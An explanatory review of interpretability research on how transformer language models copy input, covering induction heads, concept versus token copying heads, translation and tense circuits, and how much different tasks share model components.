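# Copying as a shared step across tasks in language models: copy neurons in translation and tense change

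## How a language model copies, and the terms needed to follow the evidence

A language model copies when it produces text that is already in its input. Models do this constantly, such as when they repeat a surname in a summary or reuse variable names in a program. They read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Godey and Artzi (2026) note in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60 per cent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular corpus of web text for training, have appeared earlier in the same stretch of some 4,000 tokens.

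Researchers also find copying when they are looking for something else. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, searched Qwen 3 8B, an openly available chat model with 8 billion parameters, for the few internal numbers, or neurons, that make it put a verb in the past tense (publish → published). Adding a fixed amount to each of 32 neurons was usually enough. But when the same 32 were switched on in ordinary conversation, the model answered a question about the novelist Annie Ernaux in the past tense and then repeated its sentence over and over. The label "past-tense neurons" may therefore describe only part of what the set does. Boosting or deleting the set to control tense will probably also change how the model repeats its input.

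Ernst and colleagues suspected that the model changes tense by both copying the input word and transforming it. Judging that idea requires some knowledge of how copying works inside a model and of what different researchers mean by "neuron".

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, and not always where a reader would. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which is a single token after a space but becomes "R" and "alph" without one. A model repeating a name may therefore have to produce different tokens from those in the input.

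The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. Each layer contains two kinds of part. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and several work side by side in a layer. The MLP block (the initials stand for multilayer perceptron) then processes one token position at a time. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a layer takes the stream $x$ at one position and computes

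$$x_{mid} = x + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}_h, \qquad x_{next} = x_{mid} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_{mid}).$$

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the parts of the model only add to the stream, the logit of "published" is a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLP blocks, plus a little from the embedding. A rescaling step before each read of the stream complicates the sum, but the logit can still be split into these contributions. Researchers rely on this when they write that a head "raises the logit" of a token.

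A zero-shot prompt contains only the item to work on. A 10-shot prompt puts ten worked examples before it, and the model can infer the task from them without further training. Most people call this in-context learning, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term to mean that models predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th. The two abilities tend to occur together, but evidence about the second does not necessarily apply to a ten-example translation prompt.

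### Two things that go by the name of neuron

An MLP block multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the outputs by a second matrix before returning the result to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the outputs of the nonlinear function and call all other single values "units" or "dimensions".

Ernst and colleagues study neurons inside attention heads rather than MLP units. Before an attention head writes to the residual stream, it computes a short vector, 128 or 256 numbers long in the models they tested, which an output matrix projects to the full width of the stream. Their neurons are the coordinates of that short vector at the last token of the prompt. Qwen 3 8B has 36 layers of 32 heads with 128 coordinates each, or 147,456 neurons, so a set of 32 is about 0.02 per cent of them.

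The distinction matters because the axes of a head's short vector are to some extent arbitrary. Suppose a head has just two coordinates, and on some input they are (3, 4). If we rotate the axes so that the same vector becomes (5, 0), and adjust the output matrix to undo the rotation, the head writes exactly what it wrote before and the model's behaviour is unchanged on every input. Yet on that input the first "neuron" is now 5 and the second is zero. This doesn't work in an MLP block, because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately and a rotation would change the result. Elhage and colleagues conclude that it doesn't really make sense to study individual coordinates of a head's queries, keys or values, and they put the output vector in the same class.

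This argument concerns only what the architecture encourages, so training could still settle on meaningful axes for attention-output neurons. Ernst and colleagues also found that 8 to 64 of these coordinates typically suffice to switch a task on, so they clearly can be used to change the model's behaviour. It is harder to say whether each coordinate has its own function. One direct test would be to rotate every head's coordinates at random and run the search again. If it found equally small sets, the original coordinates would be merely convenient. Attention-output coordinates and MLP units are also different kinds of component, and 32 of one is not the same amount as 32 of the other, so studies that count one kind cannot be compared directly with studies that count the other.

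### The induction circuit, step by step

The best-understood copying mechanism involves two attention heads. Each head does two separable jobs. It determines where to read from by assigning weights to the current position and earlier ones, and it determines what information it carries from those positions to the current one. Elhage and colleagues call the first the QK circuit (for query and key, the two vectors a head compares) and the second the OV circuit (for output and value).

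When a text contains "Marie Curie" and, some sentences later, "Marie" again, the circuit makes "Curie" more likely as the next token. The usual shorthand for this pattern is [A][B]…[A], where [A] is "Marie" and [B] is "Curie".

Copying begins at the first "Curie", where a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the preceding token, "Marie", and writes information about it into the residual stream at that position. This information occupies a different part of the vector from "Curie" itself, so neither overwrites the other.

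When the model reaches the second "Marie", an induction head in a later layer compares a query computed from that token with keys computed from the traces stored at earlier positions. The best match is at "Curie", whose trace is "Marie", so the head puts most of its attention there.

Finally, the head reads the identity of the token it attends to, carries this to the current position, and raises the logit of "Curie" through its output matrix.

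The head finds "Curie" almost entirely by matching the "Marie" before it, and it outputs only the identity of "Curie". The circuit therefore works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in the training data. When there is no earlier "Marie", the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

The circuit needs two layers because a head scores each position using only the information stored there, and without the first head's trace, that information doesn't include the previous token. One-layer models therefore never develop induction heads. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could combine the current token with the previous one, which makes the first head unnecessary. One-layer models then gained the in-context learning they otherwise lack, in the sense of predicting later tokens better than earlier ones.

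The weights of larger models are much harder to read, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head in these models by its behaviour. When a sequence of random tokens is repeated, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and its output must raise that token's logit. Using random tokens rules out a simpler head that only predicts which word in the context would fit. A related kind, the concept induction head, copies a whole word's meaning instead of its separate tokens.

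Outside checks support most of this account. In a comment published alongside the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the attention of each head in two-layer models with an idealised version and measuring how much of the damage from deleting the head this avoided. The idealised version avoided 99 per cent of the damage for the previous-token head. For the induction head, exact [A][B]…[A] matching avoided about 65 per cent, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points. These matching rules therefore leave about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in such small models. GPT-2 also seems to have a second way of building the circuit, which uses stored position numbers instead of the trace.

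### Scoring a head for copying

Induction heads are only one kind of copying head. A head copies if its output raises the logit of whatever token it attends to, regardless of why it attends to that token. Elhage and colleagues wanted a test for copying that uses only the weights.

Multiplying the embedding matrix, the head's value and output matrices, and the final matrix that produces logits gives one square table. Each entry is the amount by which attending to one token changes the logit of another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so its eigenvalues are a useful summary. An eigenvector is a mixture of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own logits. Copying requires positive eigenvalues, whereas a random table has about as many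 negative as positive ones.

Researchers usually summarize the eigenvalues with a single number, their sum divided by the sum of their absolute values. It ranges from −1 when all are negative to 1 when all are positive. Three hypothetical heads with a two-word vocabulary, "cat" and its French translation "chat", illustrate this measure.

| Toy head | Attending to "cat" adds | Attending to "chat" adds | Eigenvalues | Score |
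|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | cat +2, chat +1 | cat +1, chat +2 | 3 and 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Translator | cat 0, chat +2 | cat +2, chat 0 | 2 and −2 | 0/4 = 0 |
| Odd case | cat −1, chat +2 | cat −4, chat +5 | 3 and 1 | 4/4 = 1 |

The copier gets the highest possible score. The translator gets zero, although it passes on the meaning of the word it attends to. The odd case has the same eigenvalues as the copier, yet attending to "cat" lowers the logit of "cat". Elhage and colleagues warn about this possibility. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the table's diagonal, which holds each token's effect on itself, so a high score shows only that copying happens on average.

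By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were copying significantly, which agreed with inspection by eye. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that carry over some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model conjugate verbs. They think this is copying in a meaningful sense, but admit that they have no fully satisfactory definition. This complicates the question of tense-changing neurons, because one would like to separate copying from handling tense, and a head that copies tense does both.

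For large models, Olsson and colleagues use a different copying score, measured by running each head on random text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, a head that repeats text literally scores 0.89, and one that helps translate between English, French and German scores 0.20. The translation head attends to the right place in a repeated sequence at least as well as the literal copying head (0.85 against 0.75). This pattern resembles the toy translator's, though these are not eigenvalue scores. A head can find its source as a copying head does and still write something other than a literal copy.

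### Three behaviours called copying

Using the word "copying" for three behaviours causes much confusion. A 10-shot-style prompt, cut to two examples, distinguishes them: "cat → cat, dog → dog, bird →".

The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, but applying its rule mechanically to this prompt gives the wrong answer. The current token is the arrow, and earlier arrows came just before "cat" and "dog", so the plain rule raises the logits of those two words.

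That result is an instance of repeating an answer from the examples. This is usually an error, because the model outputs an answer that was correct for an earlier item. In a translation prompt, the model would give the French word for some other English word.

The right answer is "bird", so the model has to reproduce the query word, the item it has been given to work on. "Bird" occurs only once in the prompt, so there is no earlier "→ bird" to continue. Some head must attend to the query word and raise that word's logit, which even the simple copying heads of a one-layer model can do in principle. Ernst and colleagues test this behaviour with their copy task, in which the correct output is identical to the input.

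These behaviours overlap in longer outputs, because once a model has reproduced the first token of a passage, it is continuing a repeated sequence and the induction circuit can take over. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits, and found that copying forwards was consistently easier than copying in reverse. An induction circuit helps only with forward copying. When they had models reproduce nonsense paragraphs of about 500 tokens, the errors mostly began just after a token that was followed by different tokens in different places in the paragraph, so matching on that token alone could not determine what came next. Both findings suggest that large models rely on induction to copy long sequences.

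The first token is different, and Ernst and colleagues score only the first token of each answer in their accuracy tests. Their copy task therefore measures whether the model reproduces the query word. In the looping reply about Annie Ernaux, the model seems instead to be continuing a repeated sequence in its own output. The same neurons might drive both behaviors, but showing that would take separate evidence.

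### What happens when copying has its own route

An experiment by Godey and Artzi bears on whether a model would still build all these heads if it had another way to copy. They trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with a second output mechanism alongside the usual one. They call this mechanism a Copy-Paste head, but it sits at the end of the model and produces predictions directly, so it is not an attention head in the sense used so far.

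The mechanism scores every position in the context against the current state and turns the scores into probabilities. It then adds up the probabilities of positions that hold the same token. If "Curie" stands at two positions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the mechanism gives "Curie" 0.7. The final prediction mixes this with the ordinary one:

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{ordinary} + \lambda\,p_{copy}, \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-s).$$

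Here $c$ is the probability that the ordinary output assigns to a special "copy" token, and $s$ is the probability that the copying mechanism assigns to a "nothing to copy here" option. With $c = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$, copying gets a weight of 0.81. The training data don't label when to copy, so the model learns this from ordinary next-token prediction.

Godey and Artzi then gave the models random tokens followed by an exact repeat, as in the definition of an induction head. They counted an attention head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it put on average more than 0.3 of its attention on the token that had followed the current one in the first half. On sequences of 128 tokens (64 random tokens and their repeat), the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the copying mechanism had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but they still copied better. On sequences of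 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention predicted the repeated half worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary, while its counterpart with the copying mechanism predicted it almost perfectly.

Ordinary models find copying hard even though many of their heads are devoted to it, and Godey and Artzi trace the difficulty to the output. The matrix that produces the logits is far narrower than the vocabulary, and during training it discards more than 99 per cent of the correction signal (by norm) passing back into the model. In one test, every sequence was a single symbol repeated, which is about the easiest pattern there is. A small ordinary model reached only 34 per cent accuracy when the vocabulary had 512,000 symbols, while the same model with the copying mechanism solved the task at every vocabulary size. The mechanism lost most of its benefit when they blocked the correction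 signal that flows back through it.

The number of copying parts is a poor guide to how well a model copies, because it depends on what other routes the model has and on where one sets the threshold for counting a part. Likewise, a large share of copy neurons in a set found for tense change would not by itself mean that the model is good at copying, or that copying is most of the task.

### Switching a behaviour on and removing it

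Researchers test whether a part causes a behaviour in two main ways. In an intervention of the kind Ernst and colleagues use, they run the model on a zero-shot prompt, where it mostly fails at the task, and add an amount $\delta$ to a neuron's value $a$ on the way through. The effect is the change in the correct token's logit,

$$\mathcal{E}(\delta) = f(x_0 \mid a \leftarrow a+\delta) - f(x_0),$$

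where $f(x_0)$ is that logit on the untouched prompt. A large effect shows that the neuron can help bring the behaviour about. An ablation goes the other way: researchers start from a prompt on which the model succeeds, remove a part's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and see whether performance drops. A drop is evidence that the model was relying on the part.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can disagree. Suppose that without help from two heads, the correct token trails its nearest rival by 2 logits, and that each head adds 3 to it. The token leads by 4 with both heads active and by 1 with either removed, so a researcher who ablates one head at a time sees no change in the answer and may conclude that neither head matters. Yet on a prompt where both heads are inactive, activating either one is enough to produce the correct answer. A part can also be necessary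 but unable to start the behaviour alone. For example, an induction head needs the information that the previous-token head writes.

Both methods also have side effects. A large $\delta$ can push a neuron to values it never takes in normal use, and the model's response may then reveal little about how it ordinarily works. Ablation can do damage unrelated to the deleted part's function. Olsson and colleagues point out that deleting a head may shift the inputs of a later MLP block enough to break it, even if the head had no meaningful role. In their small models, deleting induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning, as expected, but deleting most other heads increased it. They attribute this increase to the damage making ordinary prediction worse, which left more room for context to improve it, and their score measures that improvement. They had no ablations for their largest models,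 where the case for induction heads is mainly correlational.

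## What copying contributes to translation and to changing tense

To turn "publish" into "published", or the English "cat" into the French "chat", a model has to move information about the query word to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer, and change the word's form. The carry-then-change hypothesis extends Ernst and colleagues' idea about tense to other tasks. Under this hypothesis, some parts of a model carry a word to the output and other parts change it, and repeating, translating and changing tense all use the same parts to carry the word.

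It could easily be false. The toy translator head described earlier moves a word and translates it in a single step, and a model made of such heads would share little between copying and translating. Alternatively, the model might translate "cat" into "chat" at the position of "cat" and then move the French word forward.

Experiments can distinguish these possibilities. If researchers delete the carriers, performance on all three tasks should drop, but the wrong answers should still have the right form, such as another French noun or another past-tense verb. If they delete the parts that change the word, the model should repeat the word unchanged and answer "publish". They can also transplant the carriers' output from an English-to-French prompt about a cat into an English-to-Chinese prompt about a dog. Under the hypothesis, the model should answer with the Chinese word for "cat". If it answered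 with the French word "chat", the word must have become French before the carriers moved it.

If a model could still translate after losing every copying component, that would count against the hypothesis that translation and tense change share a copying step. It would also count against the hypothesis if a model that could no longer change the word produced gibberish instead of copying it. Overlap by itself is weak evidence, because two tasks can share components that only detect the layout of the prompt. It also matters whether the copying components pass on a word's tokens or its meaning.

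### Carrying tokens and carrying meanings

A plain induction head copies one token at a time, which is little help in most translation. A tokenizer may split the French for "potatoes" into four pieces and the English into two, so the pieces don't correspond. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, therefore looked for heads that copy whole words. They borrowed the idea from the psychology of reading, which distinguishes between converting letters into sounds and going straight to a word's meaning. After a brain injury, one patient could still reach the meanings of words but could no longer read their letters, and he read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school".

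Their prompts begin with a string of random tokens followed by a word or name of several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing). After a line break come the same random tokens again, and then "w". A model that copies well should now predict "ax". In a corrupted version of the prompt, other random tokens take the place of everything before the line break, so there is no "waxwing" to copy. Feucht and colleagues ran the corrupted prompt but restored one head's output from the intact prompt, at a single position, the last random token before "w". The head's concept copying score is the average gain in the probability of the word's second token:

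$$\mathrm{ConceptCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt, } h \text{ restored}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt})\Big].$$

Here $C$ is a set of 1,024 names from a dataset of facts, and $c_2$ is the second token of the name $c$. At the position where the restored head acts, the next token is "w", and "ax" comes one step later. A head that raises the probability of "ax" must therefore have passed on more than the next token. The token copying score uses the same procedure but replaces the name with random tokens and measures the gain for the first one.

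Feucht and colleagues scored every head in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B on token copying and concept copying. In each model the two scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. The best concept-copying heads are mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while the best token-copying heads are more scattered and more often in late layers. When Llama 2 is about to copy "windowpane" (window, p, ane), its token induction heads attend to "window", the next token to be produced. Its concept induction heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word, where earlier research suggests that models store information about the whole word. Across the heads of this model, the token copying score correlates at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept copying score correlates at 0.44 with attention to the end of the word.

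Feucht and colleagues tested whether concept heads just copy any two tokens at once by measuring the gain for the second of several random tokens. In all four models, the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real names. Concept heads and token copiers aren't perfectly separate, though, as the third-best token copier in Llama 2 also attends to the ends of words. The effects of single heads are also very small. The top concept head in Llama 2 raises the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points, about ten times as much as the next head. Below first place, the ranking depends on tiny differences, so deleting many heads together is a more convincing test.

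For that test, they gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with the English translations of the first nine, and the model had to supply the tenth. In other versions the second list held synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies, and one version consisted of nonsense made from random tokens. They used 1,024 prompts per task, scored the first token of each answer, and left out pairs of words that begin with the same token, except in the copying tasks. To delete a head, they replaced its output at every position with its average over random documents. The results for Llama 2 were as follows.

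| Task | After deleting concept induction heads | After deleting token induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translating into English | falls | holds up |
| Giving synonyms and antonyms | falls | holds up |
| Copying English words | holds up | holds up |
| Putting English words in capitals | holds up | holds up |
| Copying nonsense | holds up | fails |

Models use the concept heads to translate and the token heads to copy nonsense, but they can copy English words with either. Feucht and colleagues also tested longer texts after deleting 32 token heads. Llama 2, which normally copies a repeated sentence exactly, began to paraphrase it, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranging the clauses that followed. Llama 3 rewrote a four-line Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The other three models also changed the code, but their versions no longer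 did the same thing. The researchers chose to delete 32 heads because this produced paraphrase without stopping the copying altogether, so these examples show the effect but don't measure how common it is.

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 broadly follow the same pattern, except that deleting concept heads in OLMo 2 also harms the copying of nonsense. In Pythia, deleting token heads also harms translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and Feucht and colleagues think its two routes may not have fully separated yet. Some of the best concept heads in OLMo 2 scored highly as token copiers earlier in training, which fits the idea that one kind develops out of the other. Pythia's training history shows this less clearly.

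These results suggest that translation and ordinary repetition both copy meaning, but that translation relies much less on copying tokens. The choice of copying task should therefore affect how much a copying set overlaps with a translation set. A task made of ordinary words can recruit both routes, so the overlap might consist largely of components that carry meaning. With nonsense strings, most of that overlap should disappear. Word length matters too, since deleting concept heads did less damage when Feucht and colleagues restricted translation to single-token French words. They infer that token heads may help with such words.

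The experiments did not include tense change. The closest task was capitalisation, which also changes a word's form while keeping the word. Llama 2 can still capitalise words when either kind of head is removed, while Llama 3 seems to use a combination of both. By analogy, changing "publish" to "published" would probably depend less on the meaning route than translation does, because so much of the spelling stays the same.

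### Choosing the word and choosing the language

Feucht and colleagues also carried out the transplant. One prompt asked for the Italian translation of a Spanish word for "child", and another asked for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. They moved the outputs of the top concept heads from the last position of the first prompt to the last position of the second, and Llama 2 answered with the Chinese word for "child". The moved outputs carried a meaning that the rest of the model could express in Chinese, as carry-then-change predicts. If they had carried a finished Italian word, the answer should have been Italian. The effect was strongest with about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads.

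Researchers can also do the opposite, changing the output language while keeping the meaning. Function vector heads are attention heads whose output encodes the task a prompt calls for, and activating them can make a model perform that task in a new context. When Feucht and colleagues moved the output of these heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, Llama 2 translated the German word into English instead of Russian, so the meaning and the output language come from different groups of heads.

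The language transplant worked from French–English into German–Russian but failed from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese, where the answers did not switch to Italian. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score is also, by a wide margin, the strongest function vector head. The two roles may be distinct but share some components. If so, a researcher who sorts components into two lists would need to put that head in both to describe it correctly.

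Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found a similar division for whole sentences. They studied how base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families translate between English and ten other languages, including French, Chinese, Swahili and Wolof. Each prompt gave five example translations and no instruction, so the model had to infer that it should translate and into which language.

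They then spoiled the examples in two ways. To isolate the choice of language, they kept the examples as correct translations but put them in various wrong languages. To isolate the preservation of meaning, they kept the right language but replaced each translation with an unrelated sentence. For each head $h$, they ran the spoiled prompt with the head's average output from intact prompts and measured

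$$\Delta_h = \log p(y \mid \text{spoiled prompt, } h \text{ restored}) - \log p(y \mid \text{spoiled prompt}),$$

where $y$ is the correct next token. A sentence has many tokens, so they made this measurement at the point in the translation where the intact and spoiled prompts led to the most different predictions. For larger models the choice of position turned out to matter little.

Only 5 to 10 heads stood out for each kind of damage, less than 1 per cent of the total, and they were largely the same heads in all 20 directions. The language heads and the meaning heads (which Lasnier and colleagues call translation heads) were mostly different. For the top 5 per cent of each kind in Gemma 3 12B, the Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one) was 0.13, which means that about 23 per cent of each set was also in the other. Two random sets of that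 size would have an index of about 0.026, so the overlap was about five times what chance would produce.

The heads also control the output. Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B a sentence with no examples or instructions, and added the average outputs of 1 per cent of the heads of each kind. The model then translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. Adding the outputs of only one kind gave poor translations.

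Deleting heads had less symmetrical effects. With 1 per cent of the language heads removed, Gemma could no longer write reliably in languages other than English and mixed several languages within a sentence. When translating into English, it kept writing in English whichever heads were removed, probably because English is its default. Removing meaning heads reduced translation quality sharply into English and more gradually out of English. When translating out of English, the model often repeated the source sentence, and its other outputs were bad translations.

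The meaning heads probably signal that meaning should be preserved, rather than carrying the meaning themselves. The spoiled prompts still contain the sentence to translate and lack only the evidence that an answer should match its question. The outputs that induce translation are also averages over many prompts with different sentences, so they cannot contain the meaning of the particular sentence being translated. Other parts of the model must carry it. This would explain the repetition, because the model still has access to the source sentence but lacks part of the signal to translate it. If the meaning heads were the carriers, then without them the model should write fluent French about something else.

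Studies of translation can therefore identify at least three kinds of components, which carry the word's meaning, select the language, or signal that the answer should mean the same as the question. Ordinary repetition plausibly needs that signal too, since a copy means the same as the original. If so, neurons shared by translation and copying may not be copying machinery in the strict sense.

### When copying competes with translation

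Most of this evidence comes from fully trained models. To see whether copying or translation develops first, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained their own model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 37 billion tokens. Half the tokens were English, and the rest were divided equally among Chinese, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. They deliberately left out translated texts, although the web pages will have contained some. They saved the model every 185 million tokens, which produced 200 snapshots.

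At each snapshot, they tested word translation in all 72 directions. Each prompt contains five example pairs and then a query, such as the English word "dance" with a request for the German. They used 100 query concepts, covering common and rarer nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and accepted any of several valid translations. In 4.4 per cent of the word pairs, the correct answer is identical to the source word. For example, "ala" means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian, so copying its tokens gives the correct translation. The examples never include such a pair, which may discourage copying a little. In a companion task, the source and target languages are the same, so the model only has to repeat the word.

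Körner and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the first, the model learns grammar and copying quickly, and by 9.5 billion tokens it repeats words with 94.1 per cent accuracy. It also copies when it should translate. Mistaken copying is the most common kind of error over training as a whole, peaking at 53.2 per cent of all errors. Early on, the model tends to repeat answers from the examples, and these repetitions peak at 33.6 per cent of outputs at 6.7 billion tokens. After about 7.5 billion tokens, it more often repeats the query word, which is still wrong but comes from the right place in the prompt.

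The second phase begins at around 11 billion tokens, when the model first translates words that share no tokens with their translations. From then on, mistaken copying declines steadily, and accuracy reaches 32.1 per cent by the end. Words with partial overlap are easier and come earlier, so shared tokens help, but they can also cause errors. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, the model answered "irréparable" (irreparable) instead of "erroné". It had copied the opening token "irr" and completed it as a French word, which is carry-then-change in a sense, but it kept only part of the spelling and lost the meaning.

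The order of learning doesn't show that translation is built on copying, because a simple skill can be learned first and later interfere with a harder one. Interventions are more informative. Körner and colleagues traced much of the copying to the value matrices in the OV circuits of attention heads in the lowest three of the model's 24 layers. Doubling these matrices nearly tripled copying in the final model. Halving them reduced copying of the source word but lowered translation accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, mostly on words where copying gives the right answer. Since the translation is identical to the source word in 4.4 per cent of the word pairs, this is roughly the loss we would expect if the rest of translation hardly used these copying parameters.

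The finished model even seems to counteract copying. Körner and colleagues measure the model's preferences after each layer by applying its final output matrix early, a technique called the logit lens. In the upper layers, the model's preference for correct translations that share tokens with the source word weakens, even when it ends up choosing them. Its preference for correct translations without shared tokens doesn't weaken in this way. A mechanism that suppresses copied tokens in general would have this effect.

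Körner and colleagues also built hybrids that combined the top and bottom layers of the finished model with the middle layers of earlier snapshots. With middle layers taken after 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the hybrid reached 90 per cent of the final accuracy. So the middle layers could support translation well before the whole model used them effectively. When the bottom and middle layers came from the finished model instead, the early peak in copying disappeared. They conclude that the lower and middle layers together suppress copying, and that the translation mechanism contributes to this.

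These results come from a single small model whose training had not converged, but they fit the deletion experiments in Llama 2, where the model could still translate after losing token induction heads. Translation requires the meaning of a word to reach the output, and copying tokens is mainly a competing strategy that gives the right answer for some words. If a set of translation neurons also makes a model repeat its input, the set could contain neurons that carry meaning or neurons that strengthen token copying. Boosting the set would help translation in the first case and harm it in the second.

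### Tense: a word and an ending

Researchers found single neurons for tense in translation systems before the current kind of language model existed. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, to translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish. They also trained auto-encoders, networks of the same design that only had to reproduce their English input. They trained three networks for each of these six tasks. A neuron here is one of 500 numbers in the top layer of the part that reads the sentence, not an MLP unit or a coordinate of an attention head.

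One neuron in an English–Arabic network tended to be positive on present-tense verbs such as "recalls" and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published". It also detected the irregular past tense "held", so it didn't rely only on endings, though it responded weakly to plural nouns like "videos" too. Bau and colleagues searched each of the other networks for the neuron that correlated most strongly with this one. Ignoring sign, the strongest correlations were 0.69 for French, 0.66 for Arabic, 0.56 for Spanish, 0.51 for Chinese and 0.50 for Russian. For the three auto-encoders, they were 0.33, 0.19 and 0.03. The researchers took this to suggest that a tense neuron emerges in networks that learn to translate but not in those that only learn to copy.

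The idea is plausible, because a network can repeat "published" without treating it as the past tense of anything. But the evidence is weak. It rests on similarity to one neuron in one network, and the weakest Spanish and Chinese matches, at 0.22 and 0.18, are at best barely higher than the auto-encoders' middle value. The auto-encoder must also preserve the difference between "publish" and "published" to reproduce its input, though it may spread that information over many neurons. The comparison supports the claim that copying alone gives a network less reason to concentrate tense in one place.

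The tense neurons did have causal effects. In an English–Spanish network, changing just the one neuron that best predicted tense switched a verb from past to present in 67 per cent of cases and from present to past in 49 per cent. In many of the failed cases, the verb lost its tense.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same But Different*, provide the closest test of carry-then-change for tense. They gave Qwen2 0.5B, a small chat model, sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which call for "walked". To answer in English, the model must carry the verb over and change it. Chinese verbs do not change with tense, so the Chinese version only requires carrying over the same verb.

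Three heads in layer 21 behave like carriers in both English and Chinese. They raise the logits of all forms of the verb, whatever its tense, as well as those of synonyms, antonyms and words with similar spelling. Zhang and colleagues call them copy heads, although heads that promote synonyms are clearly passing on more than tokens. Deleting them pushed the correct past-tense verb down the model's ranking of possible next tokens by 142 places on average, the present-tense form by 221 and the Chinese verb by 202. In English, the top predictions after the deletion were still mostly past-tense verbs, but general ones instead of the correct verb, as the hypothesis predicts for a model without its carriers.

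Other parts of the model are involved in changing the verb's form. Two heads in layer 19 promote past-tense words in general, such as "was" and "were", and are often active in the English task but not in the Chinese one. Deleting them hardly changed the rank of the correct past-tense verb, but the present-tense form rose by 83 places on average and became the second most probable answer. These heads seem to suppress the present-tense form more than they help produce the past-tense one.

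Deleting the MLP blocks in the last four layers did much more damage. The share of English sentences in which the model preferred the past form to the present fell from 97 to 47 per cent, which is about chance. The share in which the correct verb was its top prediction fell from 58 to 18 per cent, while in Chinese that share barely moved, from 25 to 24 per cent. When the correct verb was "visited", the damaged model gave high ranks to "visit", "visits" and two Chinese words for "visit". This is the predicted fallback to copying. Because Chinese words appeared in an English task, the carriers had evidently conveyed a meaning that could be expressed in another language, much as the concept heads did in the transplant experiment. Tense change and translation may therefore share carriers of meaning, although neither study compared the two tasks in one model.

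The Chinese comparison calls for some caution because the model copied poorly even when intact, giving the correct Chinese verb as its top answer only about a quarter of the time. The test also used just 62 verbs, all regular. A model might rely less on copying for an irregular verb such as "go", which shares no spelling with its past tense, "went".

The "then" in carry-then-change should not be taken literally, because the past-tense heads, in layer 19, write to the residual stream before the copy heads do in layer 21. Information about the required tense is already at the output position when the verb arrives, and the last MLP blocks can read both. So one cannot tell from a part's position in the model whether it carries or changes, because an early part of a tense circuit may already be specific to tense and a later one may be shared with copying.

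## How much different tasks share, measured in heads, neurons and learned features

Researchers usually measure what two tasks share by finding a circuit for each, the small set of model parts that seems to produce the behaviour, and counting the parts that appear in both. The count depends heavily on how they define a part. Addition and science questions can look closely related if the parts are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, while two tasks that both take their answer from the prompt can seem to share almost nothing if the parts are single MLP neurons.

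### Two copying tasks in GPT-2 Medium

An early comparison, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), found a great deal of sharing between two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small model by today's standards. In indirect object identification, the prompt mentions Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", and the correct next word is "Matthew". In Colored Objects, the prompt lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the pencil's colour. Both tasks require the model to pick one of several candidates in the prompt and copy it. GPT-2 Medium always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. It gave the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time, although it always chose one of the three listed colours.

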